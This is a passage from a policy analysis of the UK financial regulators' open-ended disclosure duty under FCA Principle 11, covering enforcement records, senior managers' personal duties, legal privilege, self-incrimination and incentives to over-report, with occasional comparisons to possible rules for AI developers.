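We can't tell from the number of fines whether most firms comply or half of them conceal. If 100 firms each discover something they should report, and the regulator catches and fines one for hiding it, the other 99 could be 95 that reported and four that hid it successfully, or 50 that reported and 49 that hid it successfully.

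Useful early notices from firms are also missing from the enforcement record. If a firm reports a problem and fixes it under the FCA's supervision, the FCA may not issue a final notice. In 2024/25, the FCA recorded 119 voluntary requirements and written undertakings supported by its enforcement staff, up from 104 the year before. Some may have begun with a firm's own report, but the total does not show how many.

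The FCA's lists of fines for 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026 (up to 25 August) contain none on a firm under Principle 11. But the FCA has raised its bar for opening investigations, according to WilmerHale's *FCA Enforcement Trends In 2025 And Expectations For 2026* (2026), and says it is conducting fewer of them, faster. A fall in the number of fines therefore does not show that firms have become more open.

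Counting every action against a firm would create the opposite problem. The FCA's *Enforcement data annual report 2019/20* records 217 published outcomes. In 176 of them, the FCA cancelled or changed permissions or withdrew approvals, and only 15 were fines. Some of these cases are much less serious than hiding a failing bank. Brown's *FCA cancels advice firm's permissions over £11,000 unpaid fees* reports that the FCA cancelled the permissions of a small Welsh advice firm that owed it £11,106 in fees, and that the FCA's notice described the firm as not "open and cooperative".

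### Do the fines deter silence?

The available evidence is indirect. Regulatory lawyers writing in the New Law Journal about a 2026 case said they consistently advise clients to be open, because failing to disclose often does more damage than the original breach. This suggests that the fines influence the advice firms receive, but it doesn't show how often firms follow that advice.

Regulators also reward openness after a problem comes to light. In *Sapia agrees to pay more than £19m to WealthTek clients* (2026), the FCA said it had decided not to fine the firm because of its "exemplary cooperation" and its agreement to pay affected customers. Such leniency encourages firms to cooperate with an investigation, but does less to encourage them to report a problem they think nobody will find.

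A firm deciding whether to stay silent may consider both the likely fine and the chance of being caught. If it expects a £20 million fine and thinks the chance is 1 in 10, the average cost is £2 million, which may be much less than a secret deal is worth. A fine is even less of a deterrent to a firm that expects to fail if it tells the truth, because the firm may never be able to pay. Its executives may worry more about penalties they would bear themselves.

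## Do individuals owe the duty as well as the firm?

Senior managers and directors of UK financial firms personally owe a duty worded much like the disclosure part of Principle 11. Most other staff have a narrower duty to be open with regulators. A personal duty may deter an executive who would let the firm risk a fine but would not risk their own career.

### Two personal rules

Both duties are part of the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 and covered most of the financial sector by 2019. Doughty Street Chambers (2026), a group of barristers, says the regime covers around 37,000 firms.

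Individual Conduct Rule 3 requires staff to be "open and cooperative" with the FCA, the PRA and other regulators. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 also requires senior people to tell the FCA or PRA, in an appropriate way, anything of which the regulator "would reasonably expect notice". The FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* explains that Rule 3 normally concerns answers to a regulator's requests, whereas the senior managers' rule applies even if nobody has asked. The FCA reasons that senior people probably see more of what matters and have the expertise to recognise it. In effect, Principle 11's requirement to be open applies to almost everyone at a firm, but its requirement to disclose applies only to senior people.

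The FCA's *COCON 1 Application and purpose* sets out whom each rule covers. Rule 3 covers all employees except those who do only certain support jobs, such as receptionists, cleaners, drivers and IT helpdesk staff. The senior managers' rule covers holders of designated senior roles and board directors of UK firms, including non-executives who do not need a regulator's approval. It applies wherever in the world they act. For most other staff, the conduct rules apply only to work done from a UK office or with UK clients. The staff in Tokyo who kept news of the New York negotiations from MUFG's London firms would therefore probably fall outside the rules today, unless they held a senior role at one of those firms.

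The engineers at the hypothetical bank with the faulty backup system would have to answer the FCA's questions about it, but they would not have to report the fault to the FCA themselves. If their manager persuaded compliance not to report it, the FCA would treat the manager as having taken on responsibility for that decision, as it does anyone who influences a decision not to report or tries to obstruct a report.

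Ordinary staff must sometimes speak up too. Rule 1 requires integrity, and one of the FCA's examples of a breach is knowing that a regulator has misunderstood a material issue and failing, without reasonable cause, to correct it. A junior member of a bank's treasury team could break this rule by deliberately letting the PRA keep relying on a suspect figure.

### Whose job is it to tell the regulator?

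Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which records the parts of the business they answer for. A senior manager who comes across something the FCA or PRA could reasonably expect to hear must check whether it falls within that statement. If it does, they must make sure the regulator hears about it, usually through the firm, and they remain responsible for this even if they delegate the work.

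Suppose the invented bank's chief operations officer is responsible for its computer systems, and the chief executive wants to say nothing about the backup until the engineers have repaired it. If the bank stays silent, the operations officer has to report the fault, even though the chief executive wants to wait, or risk personally breaching the duty.

To decide whether someone has complied, the FCA considers whether they should have realised that the information would matter to the regulator, and whether it concerned them or their firm. It also considers whether a decision not to report followed "reasonable enquiry and analysis". A senior manager who investigates carefully and reaches a defensible conclusion therefore has some protection if the FCA later disagrees.

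The regulators can fine or publicly censure an individual, or ban them from some or all roles in the industry. A senior manager's breach can also create a duty for the firm, because the FCA considers that Principle 11 requires firms to disclose breaches of the senior managers' rules.

### Tidjane Thiam

The FSA's case against Thiam predates these rules. In 2013 it censured Thiam, who ran the group and chaired the Prudential Assurance Company, for being "knowingly concerned" in that company's failure to disclose the AIA bid. His liability depended on the company's breach. The FSA also had to show that he was personally culpable, meaning that he had acted deliberately or had fallen below a reasonable standard.

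Thiam argued that Prudential's board had agreed together when to approach the FSA, and that he should not have had to override it. The FSA replied that the timing was primarily his responsibility. He had accepted in interview that the decision whether to mention the bid at the strategy meeting on 12 February was his, not the board's. The FSA added that other people's fault would not excuse his own.

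He also said that he had taken advice from reputable experts, none of whom had told him he had to notify the FSA for regulatory reasons. The FSA accepted this but thought he had not needed the advice, because he already knew that the regulator could reasonably expect to hear about a deal of this size. The lack of such advice is therefore a weak defence for an executive who suspects that a matter is reportable.

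Thiam called the censure a grave threat to his reputation and career. He stayed at Prudential until 2015 and then became chief executive of Credit Suisse, so the censure seems to have done him little lasting damage.

### Akira Kamiya and Takami Onodera

In November 2018 the PRA fined two former directors of MUFG's London securities firm under an earlier code for individuals that contained the same disclosure duty. It fined Kamiya £22,700 and Onodera £14,945.

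Kamiya chaired the firm and Onodera was due to succeed him. On 6 November 2014 an executive at the firm's parent company told Kamiya that New York's financial regulator might restrict his US banking activities. Kamiya told Onodera the same day, and they discussed whether to inform the board and the UK regulators. They wanted advice from the firm's UK advisers, but first asked the group's US lawyers whether the New York confidentiality rules allowed them to seek it.

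The lawyers said the two men could consult the UK advisers, but warned that the New York regulator might not be pleased and advised them to share as little as possible. Kamiya took this as a strong warning against seeking UK advice, and the two men decided not to. The New York regulator announced the restriction twelve days after Kamiya first heard that it was possible.

In its final notice on Kamiya, the PRA said he should have told those responsible for reporting at his firm and, failing that, the PRA itself. In its announcement of the fines, the PRA said it would have expected to be told "regardless of the likelihood or nature of any potential outcome". This is stricter than the FSA's approach to Thiam, which accepted that some plans could be too speculative to be worth reporting. The difference makes sense, because a possible restriction on a firm's chair bears directly on whether they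 should stay in the role.

The PRA set Kamiya's fine at 10% of his previous year's income of about £325,000, then took off 30% because he settled early. In choosing the 10% figure, it considered, among other things, that his superiors in Tokyo appeared to have deliberately kept information from him. A personal duty can therefore fall on someone who is within the UK regulators' reach but has little control over the information.

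### Jes Staley

The most important ruling on the rules for individuals concerns Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays from 2015 to 2021. It arose from his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier convicted in 2008 of procuring a minor for prostitution. US authorities arrested Epstein again in July 2019 on sex trafficking charges. After press reports about the two men, the FCA asked Barclays for written assurance that its board had looked into any association and was comfortable with it.

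The chairman of Barclays replied in October 2019 that Staley had confirmed that he "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein, and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". Staley approved the letter before Barclays sent it. A month later JPMorgan, his former employer, told the FCA that it had found documents about the relationship, and the FCA compelled it to hand over emails. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) reports that Staley, in his emails to Epstein, had called him one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The FCA (2023) made no finding that Staley had seen or known of Epstein's alleged crimes.

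Staley argued that the letter was meant only to tell the FCA that neither he nor Barclays had known of or taken part in Epstein's crimes, not to define his relationship with Epstein. The Upper Tribunal disagreed. According to 4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA* (2025), a barristers' summary, it found that both statements were inaccurate, that Staley knew this, that he had been reckless in approving them, and that he had breached the rules on integrity, openness and disclosure. The tribunal upheld his ban from senior roles but cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

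The Upper Tribunal also said, repeating its earlier decisions, that the FCA cannot do its work effectively unless it can rely on firms and individuals to bring it matters that affect their ability to comply with the rules. It confirmed that the senior managers' disclosure rule sets an objective standard and applies even when the regulator has not asked for information. But in this case the FCA had asked Barclays a question and Staley had approved a misleading answer, so the ruling is strong authority against half-truths but offers much less guidance on what a senior manager must volunteer.

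### What does personal liability add?

Staley's case shows one advantage of a duty on individuals. He knew far more about his friendship with Epstein than anyone else at Barclays, and the bank had to rely on what he told it, so a duty on the bank alone would have been a poor way to obtain that information.

Personal liability also helps someone who wants to report a problem against a colleague's wishes. The invented bank's operations officer can tell the chief executive that silence would put them both at risk, which is easier to say than "you are wrong". The FCA now gives such people some support by treating serious retaliation against a colleague who complies with the disclosure rules as a breach of the integrity rule.

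A personal penalty may also influence an executive more than a corporate one, but this depends on the penalty. Suppose an executive would lose a £200,000 bonus by reporting a problem and sees a 1 in 10 chance that the regulator will otherwise discover it. A £50,000 fine would have an average cost of £5,000, which is less than the bonus. A ban that cost the executive £3 million in future earnings would have an average cost of £300,000, which is more than the bonus. The regulators banned Staley but not Thiam, Kamiya or Onodera.

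### Does it make people too cautious?

Kamiya's worry about breaking New York's confidentiality rules made him less willing to seek the advice that might have led him to tell the PRA. The PRA then counted his failure to take UK advice against him. A senior manager who reads the PRA's decision will probably call a lawyer early, and the FCA's emphasis on "reasonable enquiry and analysis" gives them another reason to keep a record of legal advice.

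More legal review should prevent some careless failures to disclose, but it takes time, and an executive's own lawyer is there to protect the executive's interests. In the Staley case, the original plan was for Staley to write to the FCA himself. The letter was inaccurate even though, according to the FCA's pleaded case, Barclays took over the reply after discussions that included Staley's own legal adviser.

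Fear can also lead firms to report too much. In *After months of anticipation the FCA releases its guidance*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs warns that fear may lead employers to report behaviour that falls short of the threshold under the FCA's new rules on bullying and harassment. This is a prediction about a different kind of report, though, and the individual cases are too few to show whether personal liability makes firms more open overall.

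### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA each consulted on reducing the regime's burden, which they aim to halve while keeping individuals accountable. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government said it would legislate to remove several detailed requirements from statute, including the requirement that firms certify each year that certain staff below senior manager level are fit for their jobs. It also plans to let the regulators accept notice of some senior appointments instead of approving them in advance. These appointees would still be senior managers with the same duties, and the regulators would keep their power to make conduct rules.

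The firms complained to the Treasury mainly about certification, approvals and paperwork. The FCA left the duty to disclose in place and made its guidance on that duty more explicit. Under the April 2026 guidance on getting staff to report problems, senior managers are also expected to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the firm makes the disclosures Principle 11 requires. The senior managers' rules now also apply to people who temporarily fill a senior role without approval. In its guidance, the FCA lists personal matters that senior managers should report, such as insolvency or a prosecution for fraud, and since September it has said explicitly that these can include matters from their private lives.

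### The auditor's separate duty

A firm's auditor has its own duty to report under 2001 regulations. The auditor must tell the FCA if it reasonably believes that the firm may have broken certain regulatory requirements and that this may be of material significance to the FCA. The law protects an auditor who reports in good faith from claims that it breached its duty of confidence to the client.

In August 2024 the FCA fined the accountancy firm PwC £15 million for failing to report suspected fraud at London Capital & Finance, a company that sold high-risk bonds to the public and collapsed in 2019. This was the FCA's first fine on an audit firm. PwC came to suspect fraud while auditing the company's 2016 accounts, after a senior person there behaved aggressively and PwC received misleading information. PwC eventually satisfied itself that the accounts were accurate and signed them off, but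 the FCA found that it should have reported its suspicion as soon as possible.

An auditor's duty to report can give the regulator information that the firm is unwilling to disclose. But auditors mainly examine a firm's accounts and financial controls, so an AI developer's financial auditor would be unlikely to notice an unexpected research result. A comparable duty would have to fall on someone who examines the research.

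## What may a firm keep from its regulator?

A firm may refuse to show its regulator confidential communications with its lawyers, and documents made mainly for litigation. It must still report the facts the open-ended duty covers, even if it learned them through its lawyers. A separate rule protects people from incriminating themselves, but it clearly covers only answers an investigator compels, not information people volunteer.

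### The two forms of legal privilege

English law has two forms of legal privilege. As Mr Justice Hildyard explained in *The RBS Rights Issue Litigation* (2016), legal advice privilege covers only confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. It applies even if nobody expects to go to court. Litigation privilege covers gathering evidence for a case, so it can extend to communications with witnesses and outside experts.

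Litigation privilege has stricter conditions, which Mr Justice Birss quoted in *Property Alliance Group Ltd v The Royal Bank of Scotland Plc* (2015). Litigation must have begun or be in contemplation, and conducting it must be the only or dominant purpose of the communication. The proceedings must also be adversarial, which excludes a purely fact-finding official inquiry.

Section 413 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 applies both forms to the regulators' powers. Nobody can use the Act to make a person produce or disclose "protected items", defined to cover legal advice and material prepared for legal proceedings. The protection does not apply if someone holds the item intending to further a criminal purpose. For example, a bank could not withhold its letters to a lawyer if its executives were using them to carry out a fraud.

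The FCA accepts in its supervision manual that a firm does not breach Principle 11 by withholding protected items. But section 413 protects only communications and documents, not the underlying facts.

### A suspicion at the invented bank

Suppose an employee emails the invented bank's chief executive, claiming that a senior manager altered the results of earlier backup tests to protect a bonus. The bank asks its lawyers to investigate.

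The bank must report a well-founded suspicion without waiting for the lawyers to finish. It may withhold its request for legal advice and the advice it receives. The employee's email and the original test records are not privileged, because nobody wrote them to obtain legal advice or to prepare for litigation. Sending copies to the bank's lawyers does not make them privileged, since section 413 protects an enclosed document only if someone made it for one of those purposes.

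The lawyers then interview 30 engineers, and one of them says that the manager told him to change a failed result to a pass. The bank may be able to withhold the lawyers' note of the interview, but it must still tell the FCA that it has evidence of a changed result and of who ordered the change. Saying only that its enquiries were continuing would leave out what the FCA would most expect to hear.

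### Are the interview notes privileged?

What a firm may keep from its regulator depends mainly on why the firm was investigating. In the RBS case, shareholders were suing the bank over a 2008 share issue and wanted notes from two internal investigations, in which RBS had interviewed 124 current and former employees. RBS had told the employees that the notes would be confidential and subject to "attorney-client privilege". It claimed legal advice privilege over the notes, but not litigation privilege.

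Hildyard held that legal advice privilege did not cover the notes under English law. A 2003 Court of Appeal decision, *Three Rivers (No 5)*, bound him to treat as the client only those people the company had authorised to seek and receive legal advice. RBS had authorised its employees to answer the lawyers' questions, but not to obtain advice on its behalf, so they did not count as the client. A note can still be privileged if it would give a clue to the lawyer's advice, for example by recording the lawyer's own thoughts, but a plain record of what an employee said is not privileged.

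RBS did not appeal, as the lawyers Burrell and Feldberg reported in *No Appeal Against High Court Ruling* (2017). In 2018, the Court of Appeal reached a different result for ENRC, a mining company that had claimed litigation privilege. ENRC had hired lawyers to investigate a whistleblower's allegations of corruption, who took notes of about 184 interviews. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, argued that the notes were not privileged, and the High Court largely agreed.

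Leveson, Vos and McCombe reversed that decision in *SFO v. ENRC* (2018). They found that ENRC had reasonably expected a prosecution when it began its investigation in April 2011, or at the latest when the SFO wrote to it that August. ENRC could expect a prosecution before it knew whether it had done anything wrong. The investigation's dominant purpose was to resist or avoid a prosecution, so litigation privilege covered all the interviews.

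The judges contrasted this with a 1980 case in which British Railways had to hand over its report on a fatal accident. British Railways had written the report as much for railway safety as for litigation, so litigation was not the dominant purpose. An engineering review of why the invented bank's backup failed would resemble the railway report. An investigation into the altered results would be closer to ENRC's if a prosecutor had already shown an interest in the bank.

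Financial firms often investigate a problem both because they fear punishment and because they need to understand it, fix it and report it. Principle 11 may make litigation privilege harder to claim, because it gives a firm a reason to establish the facts whether or not it expects to go to court.

### What the courts have not settled

The Court of Appeal in the ENRC case would have abandoned the narrow definition of the client in *Three Rivers (No 5)* if that decision had not bound it. The court thought the definition was unfair to large companies, where the people who know the facts rarely instruct the lawyers, and out of step with other common law countries. It left the question to the Supreme Court.

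It is also unclear when a regulator's inquiry becomes adversarial. The ENRC judges were "not sure" that every expression of concern by the SFO would count as adversarial. In *Property Alliance*, RBS's opponent argued that regulators had only been establishing the facts when the bank created its documents. Birss did not decide the point, because RBS had also claimed legal advice privilege over the same documents.

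Neither the RBS nor the ENRC case was about section 413, which protects communications between a lawyer and "any person representing his client". A firm might argue that this phrase includes an employee it has told to speak to its lawyers. But a nineteenth-century judgment that Hildyard quotes limited the word "representative" to someone appointed to obtain the legal advice.

### The FCA asks for the report

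The hypothetical bank's lawyers finish a report that sets out what happened and advises the bank on its legal position. The bank may withhold the advice, but the factual findings may be harder to withhold if the report was also meant to tell managers what had gone wrong.

RBS had this difficulty after it manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. A senior committee oversaw the bank's investigations, and lawyers attended the committee's meetings and wrote summaries for it. Birss doubted that the committee had met only to receive legal advice. If it had also met to learn what the investigators had found, a factual summary would not be privileged just because a lawyer had written it. He ordered RBS to give the documents to the court for a judge to inspect.

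If the bank's report is privileged, the FCA cannot compel the bank to produce it. But the FCA's enforcement guide, which took effect in June 2025, gives firms reasons to hand such reports over voluntarily. The FCA may consider a firm's willingness to do so when it decides what action to take, if any. If it is to rely on a report, it also wants the underlying material, including interview notes. The FCA says a firm's reluctance to provide this will "devalue the usefulness of the report" and may lead it to make more enquiries of its own. For example, it could question the engineers itself.

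### What a limited waiver does

The bank may be willing to show its report to the FCA but not to the customers who are suing it. It can offer the report under a limited waiver, giving up privilege for the FCA's purposes but keeping it against everyone else. The FCA accepts reports on this basis without agreeing that they were privileged.

A limited waiver does not restrict what the FCA does with the report. For example, the FCA will not agree to use a report only for supervision and not for enforcement. It must keep the report confidential, and unlawful disclosure is a crime, but the law allows it to pass information to certain other authorities. It normally tells the regulated firm first and lets the firm object. The law firm Allen & Overy warns in *Full disclosure* that the FCA will not always consult the regulated firm, particularly when sharing information with a regulator it knows well.

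English courts recognise limited waivers of privilege, but a firm can lose the benefit of one. RBS had shown six documents to foreign regulators, mostly under written agreements that preserved its privilege. Birss held that the documents remained privileged against others even though the regulators were free to share or publish them. He still ordered RBS to produce them, because its defence relied on the fact that no regulator had found misconduct over sterling LIBOR, and RBS could not rely on that while withholding what it had told the regulators.

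Other countries may not recognise limited waivers. Courts in Ireland and Hong Kong have upheld them, but Australia's High Court ordered inspection of documents that their owner had given to a professional body in confidence. A bank with customers in several countries therefore takes a greater risk when it hands over a report.

### Does pressure to waive privilege discourage honest investigation?

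Some respondents to the FCA's consultation thought its new guide was designed to encourage firms to waive privilege. Linklaters' *All the changes in the FCA's new Enforcement Guide* reports that the FCA rejected this. But according to an article on Mondaq, firms received credit in several recent enforcement notices for handing over reports, which are often privileged.

Whether credit for handing over a report puts pressure on a firm depends on how much the credit is worth. Suppose a firm expects a £16 million fine if it hands over its report and £20 million if it refuses. To the firm, the £4 million difference is a charge for keeping the report private, though the FCA can describe it as a reward for cooperation.

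Lawyers worry that a firm which expects to hand over its report will investigate less thoroughly. The ENRC judges shared this concern, and thought that companies without privilege over their investigations might be tempted "not to investigate at all". They also quoted an earlier judge's warning that a client without a guarantee of secrecy "might hold back half the truth" from a lawyer. In *Litigation privilege in the context of Deferred Prosecution Agreements (DPAs)* (2018), Fieldfisher expected the High Court's narrower view of privilege to have serious repercussions for incentives.

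However, secrecy does not necessarily make firms more open with the authorities. ENRC repeatedly promised to be full and frank with the SFO and eventually handed over one report, but it never disclosed its interview notes. The Court of Appeal upheld ENRC's privilege, but said that its failure to disclose the notes would have counted against it if it had sought a settlement that needed a court's approval. The court therefore thought it right to reward companies for waiving privilege. In a 1995 case that Birss discusses, another judge refused to treat everything a firm had told its regulator as immune from disclosure. She thought that such immunity might make it easier to deceive the regulator.

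None of these arguments about incentives is based on measurements of how firms behave. The fear that firms will stop investigating is less convincing for banks than for a company like ENRC, because a bank must control its affairs properly and report serious problems. More plausibly, a bank's lawyers would take fewer notes, ask narrower questions or report their findings orally, which a regulator would find hard to detect.

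The open-ended duty can work without waivers if firms report the facts honestly, but the regulator then has less evidence to check their account against. At Bank of Scotland, for example, the FSA could not judge how poor the fraud investigation had been until it saw the full report.

### Can people refuse to incriminate themselves?

The privilege against self-incrimination protects people from having to supply the evidence for their own prosecution. It is part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as International Adviser's *Know your self-incrimination rights if HMRC comes knocking* (2019) explains.

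In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights considered the trial of a former chief executive of the drinks company Guinness. Government inspectors had compelled him to answer questions, and prosecutors had used his answers against him. The court held that this made the trial unfair.

UK law now deals with the problem by limiting how prosecutors can use such answers. FCA investigators can still compel people to answer, and section 174 of the Act allows their answers to be used in most proceedings. But if the person who gave them is tried for a crime, the prosecution generally cannot mention them unless the defence does so first. The same limit applies when a regulator seeks to fine that person for market abuse. The limit does not apply to a few offences, such as perjury and misleading the regulator.

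Suppose an FCA investigator compels the senior manager at the invented bank to answer questions, and the manager admits altering the test results. The FCA could use the admission to ban the manager from the industry. Prosecutors could not use the admission at the manager's trial for fraud, but they could still use the test records.

Section 174 covers only statements that people make to an appointed investigator in response to a formal requirement. It does not cover a firm's notice under Principle 11 or a senior manager's own report to a supervisor. If a manager confesses to the FCA voluntarily, the section does not stop prosecutors from using the confession.

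It is unsettled whether Article 6 would protect the manager anyway. The manager could argue that the report was not voluntary, because the conduct rules required it and silence could have led to a fine or a ban. A prosecutor could reply that the manager chose to work in an industry with such rules. Shepherd and Wedderburn (2007), a law firm, suggested that joining a regime that requires cooperation may amount to waiving the privilege. But it was discussing disciplinary proceedings, and the argument is weaker when someone faces prison.

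The FCA has tried to reassure firms about reporting breaches of competition law under Principle 11. According to Allen & Overy's *FCA Principle 11*, it said it wanted facts and circumstances, and "neither admission nor confessions". This helps a firm decide how to word a notice, but the facts alone can be incriminating. If a firm reports that two traders agreed prices with a rival, a prosecutor who reads the notice will know whom to investigate, even though it contains no confession.

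The FCA's previous enforcement guide, replaced in June 2025, committed it to making clear whether it was compelling an answer or asking for a voluntary one, even when dealing with people who had a duty to be open and cooperative. The distinction matters because section 174 protects a manager who waits for a compelled interview more than one who comes forward. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a guilty manager to wait, even though this could breach the manager's personal duty to disclose. A law for AI developers could remove this incentive by giving volunteered reports the same protection at trial, though a US version would have to respect constitutional limits.

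## Does the duty make firms report too much?

The duty gives firms a reason for over-notification, which means reporting matters of little value to the regulator to avoid blame for silence. A firm that stays silent risks a large fine, while one that reports something trivial usually loses only a little time. But the limited evidence on Principle 11 suggests that late and missing reports are a bigger problem than unnecessary ones.

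### When is a report worth the trouble?

A firm that cared only about money would report a matter when

p × F > c

Here p is the chance that a regulator later judges the firm's silence to be a breach, F is what the firm would lose if that happened, and c is the cost of reporting.

Suppose reporting costs £20,000, mostly in legal advice and managers' time. If a breach would cost £2 million, the firm should report anything with more than a 1% chance of leading to one. If a breach would cost £20 million, which is in the range large firms have paid, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

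Many reports cost far less than this. The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2024) puts the cost of reporting an operational incident at about £1,000. The estimate comes from 46 small firms and covers staff time only. If a report costs £1,000 and a breach costs £20 million, it pays to report anything with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to a breach.

The formula leaves out the time the regulator spends reading the report and whether the regulator learns anything useful from it. A firm can therefore gain by sending a report that makes the regulator's job harder.

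The same formula also explains why a firm might not report a serious matter. Here c includes everything the firm would lose by reporting, for example if a deal leaks or the regulator restricts its business, and p is small if the regulator is unlikely to find out. An open-ended duty may therefore produce too many reports about minor matters and too few about serious ones.

### How harsher fines can make reports less useful

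The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled what happens on the regulator's side. He was writing about US banks, which must report transactions that they suspect of being money laundering. His model makes these assumptions:

- The bank can pay to check a transaction, but the check is sometimes wrong.
- The bank can only report a transaction or not report it. It cannot explain how suspicious the transaction is.
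- Investigating is expensive, so the government puts more effort into transactions that are more likely to be money laundering.
- The government fines the bank if it prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report. It does not penalise the bank for reporting an innocent transaction.
- Nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew, so the fine cannot depend on whether its decision was reasonable.

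To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 transactions are money laundering and its checks are right 90% of the time. The checks flag 180 transactions, of which 90 are laundering and 90 are innocent. They miss the other 10 laundering transactions, which are among the 820 unflagged ones.

If the bank reports only the transactions it has flagged, half of its reports are correct. If the government then has an 82% chance of uncovering laundering in a reported transaction and a 2% chance in an unreported one, it will prosecute about 74 of the 100 cases.

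An unflagged transaction still has a 1.2% chance of being laundering (10 in 820). If the bank doesn't report it, the expected fine is 1.2% × 2% × F. Suppose a report costs £100. If F exceeds £410,000, the expected fine is higher than that, so the bank saves money by reporting every transaction.

The government then receives 1,000 reports and cannot tell which to investigate first. It spreads its effort evenly and prosecutes only about 16 cases, the same number as if the bank had never checked anything. This is worse than having no fines, because the bank has spent money on checks and reports.

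A fine can also be too low. If each check costs £50, the bank will check its transactions and report the suspicious ones only if the fine is at least about £38,000. The best fine in this example is therefore between £38,000 and £410,000.

Takáts also found that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when the harm is greater, so the bank already faces a higher chance of a fine. A legislature that raises fines in response to greater harm could therefore make the reports less useful.

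### Does this happen in practice?

Takáts found some support for his theory in US data. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The US agency that collects the reports complained that institutions were filing them defensively, whether or not the transactions were suspicious.

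This evidence fits the theory but does not establish it. Prosecutors' priorities may have changed after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts himself described the evidence as scattered.

Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting by banks that inspectors had visited with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks can therefore produce useful reports as well as defensive ones, at least when it comes through inspections.

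### Why Principle 11 is different

The most important difference from Takáts's model is that a supervisor can telephone the firm for more information if a report is unclear. A bank in the model can only report or stay silent, but a firm giving notice under Principle 11 can explain how likely a problem is, how bad it could be and what it does not yet know. A large number of reports still takes time to read, but these details can help the supervisor tell the serious ones from the trivial ones.

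UK regulators can often reconstruct what a firm knew from its emails and minutes, as the PRA did at the Bank of London. They have to show that the firm was at fault, so a firm that reasonably decided not to report something, and recorded that decision, has some protection. This makes firms less likely to be penalised for not reporting something trivial.

The case for lower fines is also weaker here because Takáts treats banks as honest informants about their customers, whereas under Principle 11 firms mostly report on themselves. A firm that reports its own serious failing may lose much more than the time it takes to write a notice. Lower fines for failing to report might reduce trivial reports, but they would also give firms more reason to hide serious problems.

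### What is known about Principle 11 notices

Neither the FCA nor the PRA appears to publish how many notices it receives under the open-ended duty, or what share of them are trivial. The closest figures are for operational incidents, which firms report under Principle 11 and the FCA's rule on serious matters.

Firms reported 5,351 incidents to the FCA from 2018 to 2023, or about 890 a year. The FCA had a team of five handling them, so each person would have received three or four new reports a week. That is not many, although a single serious incident can take a lot of time. The FCA complained mainly about how firms reported. There was no standard form, so its staff had to process the reports by hand and ask firms for missing information.

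The FCA also worried that firms might be significantly under-reporting incidents, because only around 1,000 of about 41,500 firms reported one in those six years. It could not say how much went unreported. The low number does not prove under-reporting, because a small firm may go years without a serious incident. In one of the FCA's own examples, an independent financial adviser misses appointments because of a power cut and does not need to report it.

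More than a fifth of the reports arrived more than 11 days after the incident began. Some of those firms may have discovered the incident late, but delays this long suggest that firms do not rush to report everything.

Firms have a related duty to report misconduct by staff. In the three years to late 2024 they reported more than 15,000 incidents to the FCA, but only 96 concerned senior leaders, according to freedom-of-information figures in McNulty's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low*. We would expect this from the formula if reporting a junior employee harms a firm little and reporting its chief executive harms it a lot. But senior leaders are a small part of the workforce, so the low share alone does not show that firms are protecting them.

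Firms worry about reporting too much. When the FCA consulted on new rules for operational incidents, some respondents said that broad terms such as "could cause" would lead to reports of minor incidents, according to the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026). This was a prediction about the new rules and doesn't measure existing notices.

### Two UK comparisons

Two other UK reporting systems have published much better figures, but neither is an open-ended duty to report on oneself.

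The first is the system of suspicious activity reports, which banks and other businesses send to the National Crime Agency (NCA) when they suspect money laundering. They sent a record 901,255 in 2021–22, up 21% in a year, according to the NCA's *Suspicious Activity Report (SARs) Annual Report 2022* (2023). The number has since levelled off, and the IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) reports 866,616 for 2024–25. Banks sent about 85% of those.

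Some of these reports are clearly useful. The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that they had helped the authorities deny criminals £230.4 million of assets in 2022–23, 36% of the total. That figure does not show how many reports contributed, so the value could have come from a small fraction of them.

The other comparison is the duty to report personal data breaches to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which took effect in May 2018. Organisations have 72 hours to report a breach that meets the threshold. In a speech that September, the ICO's deputy commissioner said its reporting line was receiving about 500 calls a week (Dipple-Johnstone, 2018, *CBI Cyber Security*). In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not need reporting. He thought some organisations were over-reporting because they wanted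 to be transparent, wanted to manage a perceived risk, or believed they had to report everything.

The ICO closed 7,771 cases without further action in the first nine months, equal to 66% of the breaches reported in that time, according to Pinsent Masons' *GDPR 72 hour reporting window*. The ICO did not close more cases in a month than it received until December. But a case that needed no further action may still have been worth reporting, since the organisation may already have fixed the problem. The share of callers who decided not to report, one third, is a better measure of unnecessary contact.

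Going by Pinsent Masons' figures, the ICO also received about 1,300 reports a month, compared with 307 in France, 170 in Italy and 94 in Spain. All four countries applied the same European regulation, so the wording of the rule cannot explain the difference. What organisations expect of their regulator, and how easily they can contact it, may matter as much as the wording.

### Clearer guidance and informal calls

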